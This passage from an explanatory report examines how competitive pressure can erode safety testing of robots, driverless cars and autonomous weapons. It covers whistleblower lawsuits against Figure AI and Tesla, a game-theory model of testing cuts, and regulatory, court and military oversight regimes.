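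Boeing acknowledged making mistakes, said it had cooperated fully with the inquiry, and pointed to changes in its safety organisation and a thorough review of the redesigned MCAS. It rejected any link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes as "completely unfounded". That objection is reasonable, since the crashes resulted mainly from how MCAS was designed, and evidence of tired factory workers does not explain a design decision made years earlier. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report without the Republican members, but this does not change the content of the records it quotes.

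One company's history cannot show how much pressure mattered on average. Boeing also faced competitive pressure on aircraft that did not crash, but the committee looked for it in the one that did. The Boeing records are still stronger evidence of pressure than those on Uber, where the evidence of schedule pressure came only from press reports.

### What two former employees allege

Two lawsuits make similar claims about robots and driverless cars. The plaintiffs in both cases lost their jobs and want compensation, and the published accounts cover only their complaints and the companies' replies.

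Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. He sued the company on 21 November 2025, alleging that it dismissed his safety concerns because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel says that he found no formal safety procedures, incident reports or risk assessments when he arrived in 2024, and that the chief executive and chief engineer approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. If so, Figure was resisting the step that turns a principle into something a tester can check.

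Gruendel says that in July 2025 he measured the Figure 02 robot hitting with 20 times the force of the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the steel door. He says the company backed away from an emergency stop he had pushed for. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) also reports Gruendel's claim that the company removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

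Gruendel's claim about investors is more serious still. He says that Figure showed them a detailed safety plan, which they liked, and later cut it back. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* reports his allegation that Figure did this in the month the funding closed. In his account, Figure weakened the plan once the investors had less power to object, rather than because they were impatient.

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says this came only weeks after a raise and a favourable review, and that the company cited a "change in business direction". A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Figure had not yet filed a response when Kalil wrote. The two reasons are hard to reconcile if Gruendel reports the first one accurately, but a good review does not prove retaliation. Kalil notes that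 Gruendel publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in June 2025, although that post was about its battery.

Test records should settle some of this. If Gruendel measured those forces, Figure will have the data, and a court can order the company to produce them. The measurements would show how severe an injury could be, but not how likely it was. The likelihood depends on how often the robot moves that fast near people and whether it can detect them.

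Javier Medrano managed a fleet in Houston that Tesla used to develop its driving software before it launched robotaxis there in April 2026. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* that Medrano was suing the company for overextending the safety operators who supervised its test cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, Medrano says that Tesla increased his load from 15 operators, its own limit for each manager, to 38 across three shifts a day. Operators averaged 60 to 80 hours a week. He was supposed to check camera footage, ride along every week and investigate incidents alone.

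Electrek reports that one of the cars hit a member of the public at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* mentions only a collision. Medrano says he took the operator's call while effectively asleep, gave unsafe advice and could not remember it afterwards. When he complained about the workload, someone in human resources suggested putting his phone on "Do Not Disturb". Tesla dismissed him on 1 May, and he says his director blamed him for failing to delegate. Tesla has not commented publicly, and Medrano is representing himself.

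Electrek reports that Tesla then promoted one of Medrano's subordinates and brought in two more team leaders from Dallas. If there were still 38 operators, each leader would have had about 13, back within the limit. Tesla may have had other reasons for the change, but if the figures are right, it was able to find more team leaders once it decided to.

Medrano's complaint is relevant to oversight. Uber's supervisors rarely checked the recordings of their operators, and a manager with 38 operators and no deputy would struggle to check them more often. The complaint does not show that his exhaustion caused the collision, since the call came afterwards.

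### How two careful companies can both cut testing

A company may cut its testing even if everyone there cares about safety. Suppose two companies are developing similar household robots for a market worth 100 million dollars. If they launch together, they each get 50 million. If one cuts its testing, it launches six months earlier and gets 80 million, leaving 20 million for the other. But less testing adds a 10% chance of a serious accident, which would cost the company 200 million in compensation, lost sales and, if it can be priced, remorse. That is an expected cost of 20 million, which is less than the 30 million the company gains by launching early.

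The table gives each company's expected result in millions of dollars:

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

Both companies prefer 50 million each and safer robots to 30 million each and more dangerous ones. But if A expects B to test fully, A does better by cutting its own testing (60 million instead of 50). If A expects B to cut testing, A again does better by cutting (30 million instead of 20). The same is true for B, so both cut and end up worse off. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

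Cutting testing gains a company 30 million whatever the other does, so it pays as long as the expected cost of accidents is below 30 million. There are three ways to change this:

- **Liability.** If courts made an accident cost 400 million, the expected cost would rise to 40 million. Cutting alone would then bring in 40 instead of 50, and cutting alongside the other company would bring in 10 instead of 20. Both would test fully.
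- **Reputation.** If customers could tell which robot had been through proper testing, some would wait for it. Suppose the early company got only 60 million and the later one 40. The gain from cutting would fall to 10 million, less than the expected cost of accidents.
- **A shared rule.** If neither company may sell a robot before an independent body has checked its tests, both get 50 million. But the rule has to bind them both. If it binds only A, then B can launch early and A is left with 20.

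Liability is a weak deterrent for a company with little to lose. If a start-up worth 100 million dollars has a 10% chance of causing an accident, its expected loss is 10 million dollars whether the damages are 100 million or 200 million, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. A company that underestimates the chance of an accident will also cut safety too much, however large the penalty. This does not settle whether real courts and regulators can change the payoffs.

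Companies may pay more attention to legal limits than to ethical ones. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) describes workshops with a set of ethics cards, in which a commercial group said that ethics was secondary to legal constraints as a starting point for what a company may do. This is only one group, but its view fits the calculation, which includes legal penalties but may leave out a code of ethics.

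The example assumes that launching first is very valuable and that customers cannot judge safety. Evidence from other markets suggests the second assumption matters a lot. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and competition made garages more lenient. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

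Competition had the opposite effect in English hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) examined a 2006 reform that let patients choose between hospitals while the government fixed prices. Death rates fell more where hospitals had more competitors. The difference is probably that patients want safe care and could choose a hospital partly on its record, whereas drivers with smoky exhausts benefit from a careless inspection.

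Competition could make robots either safer or less safe. Parents want a robot that will not hurt their children, but they can judge its price and abilities much more easily than how hard it could hit someone. This is a good reason to require companies to publish test results in a standard form, so that they can compete on safety as well as on launch dates.

### Which steps are proved?

The evidence is stronger for the separate steps than for the whole chain, and weakest for robots:

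| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure lowers the quality of work | Most good studies in a review of 102 papers | Shown for software, with exceptions |
| Rivals make companies less strict | 28 million emissions tests | Shown in one trade, while hospitals improved |
| Staff with doubts cannot act on them | Surveys and interviews | Reported by staff, frequency unknown |
| Commercial goals change safety decisions | Boeing's internal records | Documented in one company |
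| The same happens in robotics | Figure AI and Tesla lawsuits | Alleged and, in Figure's case, denied |
| Rushed robots injure more people | No direct comparison | Inferred |

The last step is plausible, because less testing finds fewer faults and some faults hurt people, but the size of the effect is unknown. A company could measure part of it by counting the safety defects that appeared in the three months after each software release, then comparing releases that had a publicly announced date with those that did not. It would have to allow for announced releases being larger. Driverless-car companies release software often enough to try this, and a regulator could ask for the data.

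### The people who die while a safer machine waits

Delaying the release of driverless cars can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Groves, 2017), compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its scenarios differed in assumptions such as how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in all the long-term ones, where the difference was tens to hundreds of thousands of lives. The main reasons are that even a small safety advantage adds up over many miles and that cars may improve faster once they are widely used.

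Suppose driverless cars could replace human drivers for 100 billion miles a year, about 3% of American driving. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 1,100 deaths over that distance. Cars that were 10% safer would cause 990, so each year of delay would mean 110 more deaths.

The argument for early release depends on the cars being safer. If they were 10% worse, each year of early release would cause 110 deaths instead of preventing them. Nobody can show a 10% reduction in deaths before release, because that would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% difference. A company that argues that delay causes deaths therefore needs other evidence that its cars are safer, such as injury rates. Waymo now has much better evidence of this kind than its competitors.

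The case for early release is also much weaker when the delay is short. In the same example, three months of extra testing would lead to about 28 more deaths. If the testing had a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people, it would save 40 lives on average and be worth doing. Delaying a small fleet has little direct effect, since cars that drove 10 million miles a year and were 10% safer than human drivers would save one life in about 90 years. The delay matters only if it also holds up the larger fleet that comes later, and a death early in deployment could hold that fleet up for longer. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months after the crash in Tempe, and Cruise never recovered from the one in San Francisco.

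Some companies have voluntarily delayed launches. Aurora planned to launch its driverless lorries by the end of 2024 but postponed this by about four months to finish validating them. No one can know whether the delay prevented a crash.

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave up a product over safety concerns. In 2013 its employees tried out a system that drove on motorways but needed them to be ready to take over. Reuters reported in 2017 that cameras had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. Google switched to developing cars that would need no driver, though the public could not ride in one without a safety driver until years later. Uber, by contrast, cut its test crews from two people to one in 2017, and in March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian while the operator was distracted by her phone. Google's caution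 is not strong evidence that other companies could afford to do the same, because it had one of the world's richest parent companies and did not need to sell anything soon.

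## Who can make a company keep its safety promises?

In the example of the two robot makers, either a rule that bound both companies or a court that made accidents expensive enough would have stopped the race to cut testing. Whether real authorities can do the same depends on what they know, how fast they can act and whether companies change their behavior in response. Some authorities check a machine before release, some monitor it in service, and courts usually step in only after someone is hurt.

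### Tesla certifies a car without pedals

A car maker in the United States does not need federal approval before selling a new model. NHTSA publishes safety standards, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if a vehicle appears not to comply.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit dated the day service began. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and states that the audit will examine, among other things, how far Tesla relied on a decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

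Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead, but federal law limits an exempted model to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Elon Musk's strategy depends on producing millions of Cybercabs.

A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla an order with 21 requests. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) reports that the agency wants to know how a car without a foot brake control complies with the brake standard, which requires one. The agency also asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the car. If so, removing them might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. The order does not establish that Tesla did this.

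NHTSA also demanded that Tesla hand over any evidence that the car fails a standard, even from tests Tesla considered invalid, and swear that its answers were complete. This is a good way to counter the confirmation bias that Leveson criticised in safety cases, because the company has to disclose unfavourable results.

The answers were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's response is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA can read the evidence, but passengers and outside engineers cannot. An audit also does not by itself take any cars off the road.

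Even complete answers would show little about how well the Cybercab drives. The federal standards cover equipment and crash protection, and none requires a car's software to stop for a school bus. EVwire reports that NHTSA is separately developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave in real traffic. Until those exist, the agency has to deal with bad driving through its power to investigate defects and order recalls, as it did with Waymo.

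Meanwhile, NHTSA is loosening the equipment rules. It has begun eight rule changes, including ones on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. The brake proposal would remove the pedal requirement for vehicles designed only for automated driving, but they would still have to stop within the same distances. The Next Web expected the agency to adopt it before the end of 2026. If it does, Tesla may have broken the pedal rule shortly before it was removed.

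The brake proposal is sensible, since a pedal protects nobody in a car with no driver and the stopping distance is what matters. But NHTSA is removing equipment rules before it has any behaviour rules to replace them, and Tesla launched before either change was final. If Tesla faces no consequences, other manufacturers will have reason to certify against the rules they expect instead of the ones in force.

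### Countries that approve first

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to authorise a self-driving vehicle before it may drive itself on public roads, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

The British test sets a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison, but it is also harder to measure. Suppose average drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers have half as many, or 1.9. A car with 2.5 would have about a third fewer crashes than average and still fall short of the British standard, but the regulator could fail it on that basis only if it could establish the rate for careful drivers. It will probably have to rely partly on staged scenarios and expert judgement.

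The Act lets regulators demand information and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds important information, and senior managers can be personally liable. If Cruise had left the dragging out of a report to a British regulator under this law, individual managers might have faced prosecution. Outsiders can't yet measure any change in behaviour resulting from the Act. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with earlier permits for pilot taxi services.

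Under Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles, a federal authority approves the vehicle and a state authority approves the area where it will operate, so the company does not set the vehicle's operational design domain alone. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres.

The German law also ranks what a vehicle must protect. If harm is unavoidable, the accident-avoidance system must put human life first, and if it cannot avoid endangering someone, it may not choose between people by personal characteristics such as age or sex. An inspector could check that none of the planner's penalties depends on such a characteristic. A learned planner would be harder to check, since it might treat children differently because they are small and move unpredictably. Too few driverless vehicles have operated in Germany to show whether the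 law makes them safer than American ones.

The UN regulation that countries adopted in June 2026 will spread approval more widely. It is due to take effect in early 2027, and the countries that apply it will generally accept each other's approvals. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement and will keep self-certification. Manufacturers will not have to repeat the same tests in 20 countries, but they will also be able to choose where to apply. American garages passed more cars when drivers could easily take their business elsewhere, and national approval authorities could be similarly tempted to be lenient.

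For robots other than road vehicles, the main European law is the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Most makers will still assess their own machines, but an outside body must assess any machine in which a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. The household robot whose arm stops at 20 newtons uses a fixed threshold, so its maker could probably assess that function itself. If a neural network controlled when the arm stopped, and kept learning after the robot was sold, the maker would need the outside assessment. The wording could be read either way for a network that stops learning before it goes on sale.

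An authority that approves machines in advance can demand evidence while the company still needs its approval. NHTSA, by contrast, had to ask Tesla for its reasons after the Cybercab was already carrying passengers. But waiting for approval delays deployment, which can lead to more deaths if the machine is safer than what it replaces. Approval also depends on predicting how a machine will behave, and later updates can change that behavior. An update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault years after its cars entered service.

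### What the regulator knows about cars in service

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and much of the public data on Waymo comes from these reports. In June 2025 the agency relaxed the requirement. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report very minor damage.

Companies had complained that the old rules produced many reports about scratched bumpers, and the new five-day deadline gives them more time to get the facts right. Critics say a dangerous fault can hurt someone else in those extra days. Cruise's first report was prompt but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, which suggests that completeness matters more than speed. The reporting rules also cover only crashes, so they miss incidents like Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

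To learn about such incidents, NHTSA has to ask the company, and its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows how slow this can be. The request covers every version of the system and every Tesla in the country that has it, and the answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla said that a keyword search for traffic violations had turned up thousands of irrelevant records. Its staff still had to read 8,313 of them and could manage about 300 a day, so the company asked for five more weeks (NHTSA, 2026). It also complained that answering three large requests in quick succession was too burdensome. In March it got an extension on another question to 13 April, 12 weeks after the original deadline.

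NHTSA can compel a company to answer its questions, but it relies on the company to search its own files. At 300 records a day, 8,313 records take about 28 working days. That rate depends on how many people Tesla assigns to the work, and with three times as many, it could have finished in two weeks. By the time the answers arrive, Tesla may also have replaced the software they describe.

### Permits that California can suspend

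California has more direct power because a company needs a state permit to test or run driverless cars there. The state's DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco, and in November 2026 it banned Waymo from freeways but not from other streets. Each company then stopped the affected service nationwide. These are the clearest cases of an outside authority quickly changing what driverless cars did.

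Suspension works because it immediately stops the company from earning money, and the company has to satisfy the regulator to start again. A targeted ban is easier to justify than a total one because it stops the dangerous driving and keeps most of the benefit of a safer car. But the DMV has to learn about the problem first, and it heard about the dragging only from another agency.

Police had difficulty ticketing driverless cars because an ordinary traffic ticket goes to a driver. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, an officer who sees such a car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within days. The notice carries no automatic fine, but through it the DMV learns of violations that cause no crash, and it can restrict a company whose cars keep committing them. The law is too new to show an effect, and officers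 will see only a small share of violations.

The risk of losing its permit over a record of violations should be a stronger incentive for a company than fines. Supporters of ticket fines argue that a company should pay as a human driver would, but a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company with thousands of cars. If a fault caused 100 tickets at $500 each, the company would owe $50,000, probably less than the cost of fixing the software.

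Texas has relied more on companies' own assurances. It began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles only in 2026, and its law prevents cities from regulating them. This helps explain why Austin's school district could ask but not order Waymo to keep its cars away during school hours.

California's permits have done more to change driverless cars' behaviour than any federal standard. Companies and their supporters in Congress would prefer one national rule to a different one in each state, and they have a fair argument, because a lorry that crosses four states should not need four versions of its software. But it would be a mistake to override California's permits before a federal agency can stop a dangerous service as quickly as California can.

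### A jury divides the blame

Courts can examine a single accident more closely than a regulator can. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

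In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation for its share, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The verdict is important because the jury held Tesla partly responsible even though Autopilot requires a driver to stay attentive and McGee plainly had not. Similar reasoning would apply to the Uber crash.

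Tesla is appealing the verdict. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in July 2026 in Tesla's support. They want the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation alone, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

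The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They may be right, particularly if juries punish a company for one terrible accident without considering the accidents its product prevents. But compensation alone may be too weak a deterrent. If a design fault led to ten similar verdicts, Tesla would owe about $430 million without punitive damages and $2.4 billion with them. A company that expected to owe only the smaller amount might decide that a redesign was not worth the money.

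The lawsuit's main weakness is how long it took:

| Case | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | From the crash to the suspension of its California permits | 22 days |
| Cybercab | From launch to the deadline for Tesla's answers | 57 days |
| *Benavides* | From the crash to the verdict | More than 6 years |

Tesla had changed its software many times during those six years. The verdict may still influence the next design, but there is no good public evidence yet that it has. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it.

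Customers who believe a company oversold its technology have an even harder time. In October 2026 a federal appeals court undid a class action that accused Tesla of misleading buyers about its cars' ability to drive themselves, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. A buyer who feels cheated of a few thousand dollars is unlikely to sue alone, so juries may never hear cases about broken promises that injured nobody.

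New EU liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, should make some European cases easier for claimants. The rules treat software as a product, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This gives a robot maker a reason to keep the flight-recorder data that Winfield and Jirotka recommend.

### Can employees safely speak up?

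Employees can reveal records that regulators and juries don't know to ask for. Since 2012, American law has protected employees of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealers from retaliation for reporting safety defects. A 2015 law added a reward for tips that lead to more than $1 million in penalties, worth 10% to 30% of the total. In 2021 NHTSA paid over $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who reported the company's handling of engine defects.

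That payment shows that the system can bring a regulator information it lacked, but awards in smaller cases are much lower. NHTSA's penalty against Cruise was $1.5 million, so an employee who had revealed the dragging could have received between $150,000 and $450,000. That is perhaps a year or two of an engineer's pay, a modest reward for someone who might never work in the industry again.

The vehicle laws do not cover humanoid robots. California protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government or a manager, and this kind of protection matters in cases like the lawsuit against Figure AI. But there may be no binding rule on how hard a home robot can hit someone, in which case an engineer who warns that it hits too hard might struggle to show that the warning was about anything illegal. Workplace safety law helps if the robot endangers colleagues, but less clearly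 if it endangers future customers. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is clearer because it expressly covers product safety.

### Human judgement over weapons

Military machines are mostly outside these laws, and the armed forces check their own. The main policy in the United States is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), last reissued in January of that year. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The design must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person has to approve each shot.

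The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, such as operator-supervised systems that protect ships from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. After a weapon's first operational tests, further changes require testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. In this respect the directive is stricter than American vehicle law, which lets a company send new driving software to its whole fleet without a federal test.

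The policy does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. According to DefenseScoop (2023), no weapon had needed a senior review as of March 2019, more than six years after the policy's first version. That could mean that the rule discouraged risky proposals or that nobody had yet built a weapon to which it applied, so the effect of the reviews is hard to judge.

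On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's use of AI but also calls for rigorous testing. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

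Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, makes a reasonable case for updating the directive's definitions, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Congress may also settle part of the question, since a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the human-judgement requirement and some of the testing rules into law. But as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, the bill does not describe what that judgement would look like in practice.

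The tests may already be weaker, although the directive has not changed. The directive gives an important role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to assess independently how weapons perform in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he thought much of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

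The office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The number of weapons programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). That left almost six programmes for every civilian post, up from about two. The office also lost senior civilians who had dealt with military leaders on more equal terms.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that staff told the auditors they now oversaw programmes in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Fast-track programmes get particularly little oversight. In February 2026 the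 office's list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times (2026), even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to expand oversight of them. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether to require this oversight explicitly.

A test office with fewer experts will find fewer faults, and a soldier working beside an armed robot cannot find out whether anyone independent examined it. None of this proves that an unsafe autonomous weapon has reached the field. Staff who lost colleagues have reason to emphasise the damage, and some of the old work may have been redundant.
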